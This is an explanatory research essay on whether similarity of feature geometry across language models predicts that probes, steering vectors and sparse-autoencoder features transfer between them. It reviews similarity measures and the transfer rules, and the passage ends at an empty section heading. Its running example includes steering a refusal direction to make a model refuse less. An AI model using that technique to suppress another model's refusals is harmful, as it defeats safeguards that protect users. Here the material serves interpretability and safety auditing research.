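# Is geometric feature similarity necessary and sufficient for interpretability to transfer between neural networks?

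## What exactly is claimed, and why would anyone want it to be true?

Interpretability research tries to explain what quantities a neural network computes between its input and its output, and how they produce its behaviour. Developers design the training process rather than the mechanisms that come out of it, and, as the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms. Working out even a small part of one network takes a long time, and there are a great many networks. A developer may publish a language model in several sizes, each of which other people then fine-tune (train further on their own data). If an explanation found in one model also held in related models, researchers would save a lot of work.

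There is some reason to hope that interpretability transfers between networks. The universality hypothesis, as Wang, Ge and colleagues state it, is that different networks may converge on similar algorithms for similar tasks. A narrower idea concerns geometry. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a network's internal space. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the pattern of angles between these directions is similar across several language models, and infer that some tools made for one model may work in another. Krampis, Williams-King and Chanin (2026), in *Geometric Feature Invariance in SAEs*, make the much stronger assumption that similar geometry is both necessary and sufficient for reusing tools this way.

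### From activations to interpretations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of D numbers called an activation, which is a point in a D-dimensional space. D is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small model common in experiments, and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B.

A feature is a direction or other pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Suppose model A refuses requests for help with a burglary. To look for a refusal feature, a researcher averages A's activations at one layer over many requests it refuses and subtracts the average over requests it answers. The difference is a direction in A's activation space. If activations lie far along this direction when A is about to refuse, and not otherwise, the researcher has found a refusal feature.

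The researcher can use such a direction to read from the model or to change its behavior. A probe is a direction w used for reading. The researcher computes its inner product w·a with the activation a (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and takes a value above some threshold as a sign of refusal. A steering vector is a direction d used to change behavior. The researcher replaces a with a + s·d while the model runs. The model refuses more often if s is positive and less often if s is negative.

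Talking about a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a separate direction from each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that they point different ways. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy are closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model cannot do. However, steering with any of these directions produces the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much.

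Averaging works when one knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for many features at once. It rests on the linear representation hypothesis, on which concepts are nearly orthogonal directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the resulting picture of an activation as a weighted sum:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

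Each dᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, cᵢ is the strength of that feature on the given input (zero for most features), and b is a constant. The number of features N may be far larger than the number of dimensions D, which researchers call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, and the activation alone no longer determines the strengths cᵢ. For example, if three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b = 0, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature alone or from a mixture of the first two.

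An SAE describes each activation a using few features. It computes a list of "latents", f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as â = W_dec f + b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring â close to a while keeping few latents active. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and these columns are the SAE's estimate of the model's features. With luck, one latent in A's SAE is active exactly when A refuses.

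Some concepts are represented by a curved shape rather than a single direction. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that SAEs tend to break such shapes into many local, partly redundant features, so the shape is represented only implicitly, in how those features are arranged.

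An explanation has to cover how features work together as well as the features themselves. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given task, such as the components in A that detect a burglary and a request for instructions and use both to produce the refusal. An interpretation describes the algorithm the network uses. For example, A might check the topic first and the user's purpose second. Two models could both have a refusal direction but activate it through different steps. We would then learn much less from a probe that works in both than from an interpretation that holds in both.

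Now the researcher wants the refusal direction in model B. Copying the numbers from model A won't work if the two models' activations differ in size. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a direction from one does not exist in the other's space. Equal size does not help much either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint on small models no larger than Pythia-70m, reports that independently trained transformers (the usual architecture of language models) compute the same function in coordinates that differ by essentially a random rotation. In its experiments, one rotation fitted on a single batch of activations from both models was enough to transfer SAE features and steering vectors without retraining. A function that takes one model's activations into another's space, as this rotation does, is called a transfer map.

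Geometry is attractive for comparing models because a rotation preserves distances and angles even though it changes the coordinates. One can compare two models by the distances and angles among each model's activations for the same inputs (activation geometry) or among each model's feature directions (feature geometry). Krampis and colleagues make their assumption about feature geometry.

### The assumption and its purpose

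The short form of the assumption is that "geometric feature similarity is both necessary and sufficient for interpretability transfer". *From Analogous Features to Transferable Interpretability* (2026), a February abstract for the same programme, inserts the words "as measured through invariant transformations". It adds that, as a consequence, controlling geometric properties while training SAEs reliably produces safety-relevant features that transfer.

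The insertion is loosely worded, since only a score can be invariant under a transformation, meaning that the transformation leaves the score unchanged. The project's own papers make the intention fairly clear. Its *universality SAEbench notes* refer to similarity under rotation, and its *Integrated Research Implementation Plan* (2026) names two scores, SVCCA and RSA, that should stay constant when one rotates an SAE's features. So the longer form rules out a naive comparison of coordinates, but it doesn't specify which score to use or how high the score must be.

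The added consequence is a separate claim that does not follow from the rest. An SAE is a tool for examining a network, so training it differently changes the directions it finds but not the network. Two SAEs trained to look alike might therefore get a high similarity score even if the two models they examine do not share a working refusal direction.

Krampis, an associate professor at the City University of New York, writes in the Future of Life Institute profile *Konstantinos Krampis* that understanding a language model's internals takes extensive manual analysis, which limits the work to small teams of specialists. His proposal is meant to allow quick safety evaluation of new models, early detection of hazardous capabilities by comparison with known dangerous configurations of features, monitoring of how features drift in deployment, and oversight of model families too large to analyse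 one model at a time. Transfer could also save money. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that initialising a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's can cut the cost of the training run by 50%.

If geometric similarity were sufficient, an auditor who found that model B's geometry was close to model A's could trust A's refusal probe in B without checking it. If it were necessary, she would know to give up on transferring the probe and start again when the geometries differed. Wrongly assuming sufficiency is the more dangerous error, because a probe that has stopped working looks just like one with nothing to detect.

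The assumption is worded without restriction, but its intended scope is narrower. Krampis and colleagues discuss interventions that transfer within one family of models or to fine-tuned variants, and *From Analogous Features to Transferable Interpretability* adds transfer from smaller to larger members of a family. Neither text claims that a probe should transfer between any two networks. A fair test has to separate the assumption as written from its intended scope, because a counterexample from two unrelated toy networks refutes the former but may not affect the auditing programme.

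### What the authors have tested

The experiment behind the proposal uses a single synthetic model. It builds on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that generates artificial activations from known features, so researchers can compare the features an SAE finds with the true ones. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but Krampis and colleagues used a smaller one with 512 features in 128 dimensions.

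They arranged 148 of the features in 13 trees taken from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, and built each child's direction from its parent's:

d_child = α·d_parent + β·d_⊥

Here d_⊥ is perpendicular to the parent and α² + β² = 1, so the cosine of the angle between child and parent is α. The other 364 features had random directions, spread as evenly as 128 dimensions allow. A child feature could be present only when its parent was, and on average about 2.7 features were present at a time. The authors then trained one SAE, with 512 latents and a budget of 15 active latents per input, and matched each latent to the closest true feature.

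| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.971 | share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces |
| Recall | 0.783 | how often a latent is active when its matched feature is present |
| Precision | 0.372 | how often the matched feature is present when the latent is active |
| Uniqueness | 0.773 | number of different features matched, divided by number of latents |
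| Dead latents | 72 of 512 | latents that were never active |

The SAE rebuilds the activations almost perfectly, yet when a latent is active, the feature it signals is absent nearly two times in three. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and any comparison of feature geometry between real models has to rely on features found this way. The authors attribute the low precision to the large budget (15 latents for 2.7 features) and to the overlap between parents and children. They tested only one budget, so the results don't show how much each contributes. The results also include an MCC of 0.732, which the proposal spells out as the Matthews correlation coefficient. In *SynthSAEBench*, MCC means the mean correlation coefficient, the average cosine between matched latents and true features, and it is not clear which of the two the number is.

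None of this bears on transfer, because the proposal reports no second model, no transfer map, and no transferred probe or steering vector. Its abstract says that the authors "characterized geometric patterns that remain stable across models", but the results contain no comparison across models. The caption of the cosine heatmaps refers to SAE features, but the heatmaps come from the synthetic model's own feature matrix, so they show geometry that the authors put in. An earlier draft of *Geometric Feature Invariance in SAEs* promised to demonstrate that safety-relevant interventions transfer. The later text says only that the method can help assess whether they do, which is fairer.

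The research plan proposes tests on both synthetic and real models. The synthetic tests would generate pairs of models that differ by a rotation of 0 to 90 degrees, or that share between 50% and 100% of their features, and check whether similarity scores track these known differences. According to the project's notes, without known features a high score could be an artefact of the matching. The tests on real pairs, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, would transfer a steering vector from one model to the other and check whether it works, with a target correlation above 0.7 between its effects in the two models.

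Synthetic pairs alone could not settle the question. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer their benchmark as a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, while success proves much less. Krampis and colleagues say the same of their synthetic hierarchies. Testing transfer is harder still because the synthetic model only generates vectors. It has no later layers or output, so there is no behaviour to steer, such as refusal, and no circuit to interpret.

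### What would refute it

Similarity is sufficient for transfer if transfer succeeds whenever two models have similar feature geometry. One pair with similar geometry would refute this if A's refusal probe failed in B even after the best rotation. Similarity is necessary if transfer succeeds only when the geometry is similar, which would be refuted by one pair with dissimilar geometry in which the probe still works. Pairs in which similarity and success occur together support the assumption, but no number of them would prove it.

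Testing the claim requires definitions of "transfer" and "similar". "Transfer" may refer to a probe, a steering vector, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a whole interpretation, and the answer may differ among them. "Similar" needs a score and a cut-off. A high cut-off makes sufficiency easier to satisfy, because only very close pairs count as similar, but it makes necessity harder to satisfy, because every pair below the cut-off where transfer still succeeds is a counterexample. For both conditions to hold, one cut-off must separate all the pairs where transfer succeeds from all the pairs where it fails. The claim would be true by definition if two geometries counted as similar whenever some map successfully carried one network's tools into the other. That definition would not help an auditor, who would have to test the transfer to find out whether the geometries were similar.

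The claim that geometric feature similarity is necessary and sufficient for interpretability to transfer can be read in three ways. The strict reading, which is the claim as originally stated, is that similarity always brings transfer and transfer never occurs without it. A single sound counterexample to either half refutes it.

The graded claim is that more similarity tends to go with better transfer. Individual counterexamples do not refute it, so testing it means checking across many pairs whether the similarity score predicts transfer. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates what evidence against it could look like. Its method trains an SAE to give similar feature activations to the same problem in different languages, then swaps the shared feature values between languages while the model runs. Similarity scores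 rose at nearly every layer, but the features did not consistently become more interchangeable. Because the comparison is between languages rather than separately trained models, the result is only a reason for caution about the graded claim.

The conditional claim is that similarity guarantees transfer under stated assumptions. Suppose one rotation R turns model A's activation a into model B's activation Ra on every input. If we rotate A's probe w in the same way, the rotated probe Rw gives the same reading in B as w gives in A, because rotations preserve inner products and so (Rw)·(Ra) = w·a. This follows from algebra alone, but it takes experiments to find out whether real pairs of models come close enough to the assumption, and how far they can depart from it before the probe stops working.

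## How is similarity of geometry measured?

To compare the activation geometry of two models, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both and records the activations at one layer of each in a table, X for model A and Y for model B. Each table has one row per input and one column per dimension. She subtracts each column's average from that column so that constant offsets don't affect the comparison. Matching rows of X and Y come from the same input, but the columns don't correspond, and the tables may have different numbers of them. A similarity measure turns the two tables into one number.

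*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures of geometric similarity. An important difference between them is which changes to a model's activations leave the similarity score unchanged.

### The measures and what they ignore

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of rows in X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists of distances. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters.

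Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products. The table XXᵀ holds the inner product of A's activations for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ holds the same for B. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when one writes each out as a single long vector. An equivalent formula works with the dimensions instead of the inputs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. An entry of YᵀX is large when the corresponding dimensions of B and A vary together.

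Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation (or reflection) Q of one set of activations onto the other, so 0 is a perfect match:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Linear regression allows any matrix M in place of the rotation and reports the share of B's variation that A's activations predict:

R² = 1 − min over M of ‖Y − XM‖² / ‖Y‖²

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction w in A's space and a direction v in B's such that the readings Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each with readings uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs, and averages the correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only the directions of greatest variance in each model, usually enough to account for 99% of the total, and discards the rest as noise. It then applies CCA to what remains.

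A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose four inputs give the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A. Model B has the same four points, except that the second coordinate has shrunk to a tenth, so the last two become (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). XᵀX then has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 2 and 0.02, YᵀX has 2 and 0.2, and all other entries are zero. This gives

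CKA = (2² + 0.2²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(2² + 0.02²)) = 4.04 / 5.66 ≈ 0.71

Regression gives 1, since multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 turns A's activations into B's. CCA also gives 1, because the two models' activations correlate perfectly along each axis. RSA with a rank correlation gives 0. The inputs at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in A are as far apart as any two there, but they are the closest pair in B. This reversal exactly cancels the agreement on the other pairs.

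| Measure | Unchanged by rotation? | By uniform scaling? | By any invertible linear map? | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only if one first scales both tables to the same size | no | 1.27 (0 is perfect) |
| Linear regression R² | yes | yes | only for maps of the predicting model | 1 |
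| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the retained directions stay the same | 1 |

The entry for RSA depends on the choice of distance. It is also common to measure the dissimilarity of two activations by correlating their coordinates, and a rotation can then change the score.

Whether A and B are similar therefore depends on the measure. On these four points, SVCCA and RSA, the two scores in the research plan of Krampis and colleagues, differ by as much as a perfect match differs from no relation.

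With the usual 99% threshold, SVCCA discards the shrunken coordinate because it accounts for just under 1% of B's variance. If we replaced that coordinate with unrelated noise of the same size, SVCCA would still give 1, while plain CCA would fall to 0.5. A feature that is rarely or only weakly active contributes little variance, so SVCCA could discard a direction that a safety auditor cares about.

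Researchers have disagreed about which transformations should leave a similarity score unchanged. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, wanted a score unaffected by any invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo such a map. If a layer computes XW, replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W leaves the product and all later computation unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) and proposed CKA instead. They pointed out that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. Networks trained from different random starting points also tend to share their high-variance directions, and a score unaffected by stretching does not capture this agreement.

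They also proved that when a model has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a score that no invertible linear map can change gives the same value for all full-rank activations, whatever they represent. With 2,000 prompts and 2,304 dimensions, for example, a linear regression has more coefficients than data points, so it can fit anything perfectly. A researcher who uses such a score needs many more inputs than dimensions, or has to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others.

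For transfer, the similarity measure should match the kind of map used. Rotating A's probe into B's space requires the distances to match, so Procrustes distance or CKA is the relevant kind of measure. If any linear map is allowed, it can correct for directions that B has stretched or squashed, so regression tested on fresh inputs is more relevant.

### From activations to features

The same formulas measure the similarity of feature geometry if the rows of X and Y are feature directions instead of activations, but the results can be quite different.

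Feature geometry leaves out how strongly and how often each feature is active. Suppose the four activations in the example come from four features, active one at a time, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In model A each feature has strength 1, while in model B the last two have strength 0.1. Feature directions have length 1 by convention, so the two models have identical feature geometry and every measure of it gives a perfect score. But model B's activations are still squashed, so comparing the models' activation geometry gives a CKA of 0.71 and an RSA of 0.

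A low feature similarity score between two models can come from the SAEs rather than the models. Two SAEs trained on the same model share its activation geometry by definition, but they may not find the same features. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m from different random seeds, the average SVCCA between their features at the same layer was only 0.376. Those SAEs were trained on little data (100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the best public ones), and two SAEs for a one-layer model trained on children's stories scored 0.94.

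Comparing feature geometry poses another problem. The rows of A's and B's activation tables correspond because both networks receive the same inputs, but their features do not come already paired. Lan and colleagues solve this by matching features before comparing their directions.

The method takes an SAE for one layer of each model and runs the same text through both models, using 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models and 30,000 for Pythia. This only works if the two models split text into the same tokens. The method then pairs each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity over those tokens correlates most strongly with its own.

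Many of these matches are poor, so the researchers filter them. They drop pairs in which either latent is most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose latents have no word in common among their top five tokens. They also drop cases where several latents share one partner, which leaves a one-to-one list. They then put the matched decoder directions (the columns of W_dec) into two tables, with partners in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA between the tables.

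Finally, they shuffle the pairing and recompute the scores, typically 100 times. If the true pairing scores no better than the shuffled ones, the scores are not evidence of shared geometry.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. Both results are far above chance. The SVCCA result supports a linear relation between the two sets of feature directions, while the RSA result indicates that the order of the distances between features agrees only weakly. Lan and colleagues hypothesized that the feature spaces match under rotation-invariant comparison, but their best evidence comes from SVCCA, which ignores differences in stretching as well as rotation.

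The low RSA scores may again be partly due to the SAEs. Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, which should be about as similar as two models can be, scored 0.84 on SVCCA but only 0.25 on RSA.

The high scores cover only the pairs that passed the filter, which were 10% to 30% of the total in most comparisons between models, and typically 20%. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 4,796 of 32,768 pairs remained. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim similarity only for subspaces. They dropped the punctuation latents because a latent that is most active on an exclamation mark may track what came before it, such as a name in one model and food in the other, and correlation then pairs latents with different meanings. Removing such pairs raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94 in the one-layer model, whereas removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73.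 But if the filter removed the refusal latent that an auditor needs, she can learn nothing about it from the score of 0.70.

One control supports the method. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights and compared them with SAEs from the trained model. The scores were very low and only 1% of pairs passed the filter, so the similarity between trained models does not come from the statistics of the text alone.

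They also looked at groups of features for one concept. GPT-4 supplied lists of keywords, and a feature joined a group if it was highly active on one of them. These are the scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Concept | Matched features | SVCCA | SVCCA with shuffled partners | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
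| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Month names had the highest RSA, 0.76, which fits the earlier finding that several models arrange them in a circle. The 21 country features scored only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, and shuffled pairings of these features scored at least as high about 7% of the time.

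The SVCCA scores in the table seem to reflect only a single leading direction in each space, because the shuffled scores are close to what one pair of unrelated directions would give. Two unrelated lists of n numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.16 for 24 features and 0.05 for 228. The reported shuffled scores are 0.15 and 0.05. If SVCCA had averaged over many directions, the chance level for 24 features would be much higher, because CCA chooses directions that fit the data, including its noise. If the scores do reflect a single direction, 0.83 for emotions means that the features line up in a similar order along one axis, which is a much weaker similarity than a shared arrangement.

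Lan and colleagues report that a set of paired features from two models can have a mean activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. This means the paired features are active on much the same tokens, but their directions show no common pattern. They don't explain this result in detail, and it may be partly an artefact. In their appendix, an SVCCA of 0.03 between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m rose to 0.35 once they removed features that shared a partner. Either way, two features that respond to the same text don't necessarily have similar geometry.

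### Scores that arise by chance

Lan and colleagues' shuffled pairs are more than a formality, because some measures give high scores to unrelated data. Plain CKA is the best-known case. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for its value on independent random numbers. When both models have D dimensions, it reduces to

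CKA ≈ D / (D + n + 1)

Two tables of pure noise would score about 0.80 on CKA with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B. The score is high because the diagonal of XXᵀ holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are large in both models whatever the inputs mean, and they dominate the comparison when there are few inputs. Debiased CKA removes their influence and gives about zero for noise.

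Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than noise does, which lowers the chance level without removing it. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with MEG and fMRI brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling left plain CKA unchanged for MEG and lowered it only slightly for fMRI. Debiased CKA was zero for all shuffled data and slightly positive for the unshuffled fMRI data, so most of what plain CKA had measured was unrelated to the pictures.

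Searching for the best-matching layers adds to the problem. Researchers seldom know which layer of A corresponds to which layer of B, so they often try all pairs and report the highest score. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, which makes 1,092 pairs, compared with 72 for the two small Pythia models. The highest of 1,092 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 72. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and both properties raise their similarity scores even if the models are no more alike than smaller ones.

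Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any measure. One shuffles the inputs of model B, using the same shuffle at every layer, so that B's activations no longer belong to the same inputs as A's. One then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and notes the result. After a few hundred shuffles one takes the value τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, and rescales the real score s:

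calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score within the range of chance becomes 0. If the chance threshold τ is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.82 becomes 0.10. Lan and colleagues' Gemma result would stay well above 0, since random pairs scored only 0.009 and no search over layers could raise that to 0.70.

Calibration substantially weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, a well-known claim that Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even between models of images and models of text. If this is true, similarity would grow with scale by itself, which would help interpretability transfer. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed the original evidence, which consisted of 1,024 images with captions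 and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corresponding figure for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39.

One kind of measure, mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), remained reliable. For each input, it finds the ten closest inputs in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Its chance level is about 10 in 1,023 regardless of model width, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another rather than on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

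*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion. It argues that mKNN differs from CKA both in looking only at close neighbours and in ignoring the actual distances. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores distances. For each model, the measure finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all inputs, then counts the links that the two models share. This score also rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN across the 204 pairs was 0.97.

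You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. In the mildest version, a shared neighbour counts in proportion to the ratio of the smaller distance to the larger, once both models are on a common scale. The mKNN score fell to 86% of its original value. It fell to 39% in a version where a 10% mismatch removes about three fifths of the weight, and to 6% in a still stricter one. They note that part of this decline is inevitable, because a stricter test gives lower scores for the same mismatch. The rise with capability also flattened, which is more telling. Still, the 14% loss in the mildest version suggests that the distances typically differ by about a sixth, so "weak agreement on distances" need not mean that the geometries are wildly different.

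*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cautions that two models can rank all distances in the same order, and so have the same neighbours and links, yet fail a test based on CKA because one model compresses large distances more than the other. The paper also notes that the contrast between mKNN and CKA may depend partly on taking the best pair of layers before calibrating.

This debate is only weak evidence for or against the auditing programme, because it concerns models trained on different kinds of data, and there is more reason to expect a shared geometry within one model family. It does remove one argument for expecting the geometry within a family to become more similar as models grow, at least when similarity is measured by CKA.

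### When the score changes and the function does not

Calibration protects against scores that are too high, but CKA can also be misleadingly low, which shuffling does not detect. Murphy and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Davari and colleagues, which showed that one can raise or lower CKA almost arbitrarily without changing a network's behaviour. One way is to shift the activations for a subset of the inputs by the same amount. The outputs stay the same if the later layers treat the shifted activations as before. But CKA depends mostly on the directions of greatest variance, and a large enough shift creates a new one, which can lower the score.

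Stretching one direction has a similar effect. Take a layer with D dimensions that all vary equally and independently, multiply the first coordinate by a large number s, and divide by s every weight with which the next layer reads that coordinate. The network computes exactly what it did before. The CKA between the old and the new activations, however, is

CKA = (s² + D − 1) / (√D · √(s⁴ + D − 1))

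which approaches 1/√D as s grows. For D = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, namely that there are pairs of networks with the same function whose linear CKA tends to zero.

In the stretched network, A's probe gives exactly the same readings as before once the researcher divides its first entry by s. Real training is unlikely to produce such extreme stretching, but milder stretching is enough to lower the CKA score. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that a probe will fail in the other model.

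## What has to carry over for a probe or a steering vector to work in another model?

A steering vector for the stretched network needs the opposite correction, so the researcher has to multiply its first entry by s to get the same effect. Probes and steering vectors therefore follow different rules for transfer to another model, even though both are lists of D numbers.

### Two rules for one direction

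Suppose that on every input, model B's activation a_B is an affine function of model A's activation a_A, that is, a matrix M times a_A plus a constant vector t:

a_B = M a_A + t

Steering A replaces a_A with a_A + s·d. The corresponding activation in B is

M(a_A + s·d) + t = a_B + s·Md

The constant drops out of the difference, and the steering vector for B is Md.

A probe in B has to recover A's reading, w·a_A, from B's activation. This takes a map in the reverse direction, a_A = N a_B + u, where N is the inverse of M if M has one. Then

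w·a_A = w·(N a_B + u) = (Nᵀw)·a_B + w·u

where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (its rows and columns change places). The term w·u shifts all readings by the same amount, so it affects only the threshold. The probe for B is Nᵀw. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use the same two rules, with maps trained jointly so that each nearly undoes the other.

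If M is a rotation, its inverse N equals its transpose Mᵀ, so Nᵀ = M and both rules give the same vector. If B's activations are also c times as large, the steering vector's length is multiplied by c and the probe's is divided by c, but they still point the same way.

Uneven stretching separates them. Let both models have two dimensions, and let M multiply the second coordinate by 10. The researcher has found the direction (1, 1) in A and uses it both as a probe and as a steering vector. In B the steering vector is (1, 10). N multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1, so the probe is (1, 0.1). The cosine of the angle between them is

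(1·1 + 10·0.1) / (√(1² + 10²) · √(1² + 0.1²)) = 2 / 10.1 ≈ 0.20

which is an angle of about 79°. One direction in A has become two nearly perpendicular ones in B.

Converting a probe with the rule for steering vectors, or a steering vector with the rule for probes, causes large errors here. If A's activation is (x, y), B's is (x, 10y). Using (1, 10) as a probe in B gives x + 100y instead of x + y, so the reading depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. Steering B with (1, 0.1) has the same effect as adding (1, 0.01) in A, which barely changes the second coordinate.

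One unit of steering changes the probe's reading by the inner product of the probe and the steering vector, which is 2 in both models. The two rules preserve this inner product because (Nᵀw)·(Md) = w·(NMd) = w·d, but they don't preserve the angle between the vectors. CCA ignores stretching and gives this pair of models a perfect score, so a perfect CCA score doesn't guarantee that one transferred direction will work as both a probe and a steering vector.

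In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors stays consistent under every invertible linear map, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. A consistent rule does exist if the only maps allowed are rotations, reflections and shifts. Uniform scaling can be allowed too if only the steering vector's direction matters, not its length. They point out that researchers routinely compare probes with steering vectors by cosine, or add a probe's weights to activations, without stating which of these assumptions they make.

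The researcher in the burglary example used one difference of averages, the refusal direction, as both a probe and a steering vector. Some interventions need both transfer rules at once. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation a, one measures how far a lies along d and subtracts that multiple of d, which gives a − (d·a)d. To do the equivalent in B, one measures with the transferred probe Nᵀd (including its constant) and subtracts that multiple of the transferred steering vector Md.

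### Two directions within one model

The same stretching can make the best probe and the best steering vector point in different directions within a single model. Suppose the average activations for refused and answered requests differ by (1, 1) in A, and that activations within each group vary equally in both directions. The best linear probe in A is then also (1, 1). In B the averages differ by (1, 10), but the variance within each group is 100 times as large along the second coordinate. A good probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates. The Fisher discriminant does this by multiplying the difference of averages by the inverse of the within-group covariance. Here that means dividing each entry of the difference by the variance along that coordinate, which gives (1, 10/100) = (1, 0.1).

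So a researcher working only with B would find the same two vectors that the transfer rules produce. In general, the mean difference follows the steering rule and the Fisher discriminant follows the probe rule.

Whether reading and steering share a direction therefore depends on how one measures angles. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes 2024 work by Park and colleagues that unifies the two by replacing the ordinary inner product with a "causal inner product". *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues that adding a probe to an activation is valid only when the geometry is Euclidean (when ordinary distances and angles are the right ones), and that otherwise it may also change unrelated concepts.

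In real models, the direction that detects a property can be far from the one that controls the related behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that perfectly separates real entities from invented ones but lies about 83° from the direction that makes the model refuse. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families, and instruction tuning barely changed it (0.1197 before, 0.1200 after). Part of the angle may reflect that recognising an invented name and declining to answer are different things. Galeone and colleagues warn that the cosine does not predict how steerable a behaviour is.

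*Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of how models react to prior outcomes, reports that a probe succeeded but steering failed. Weak steering is unlikely to explain the failure, because steering in the opposite direction should then at least have reversed the effect, and it did not.

### A comparison across three model families

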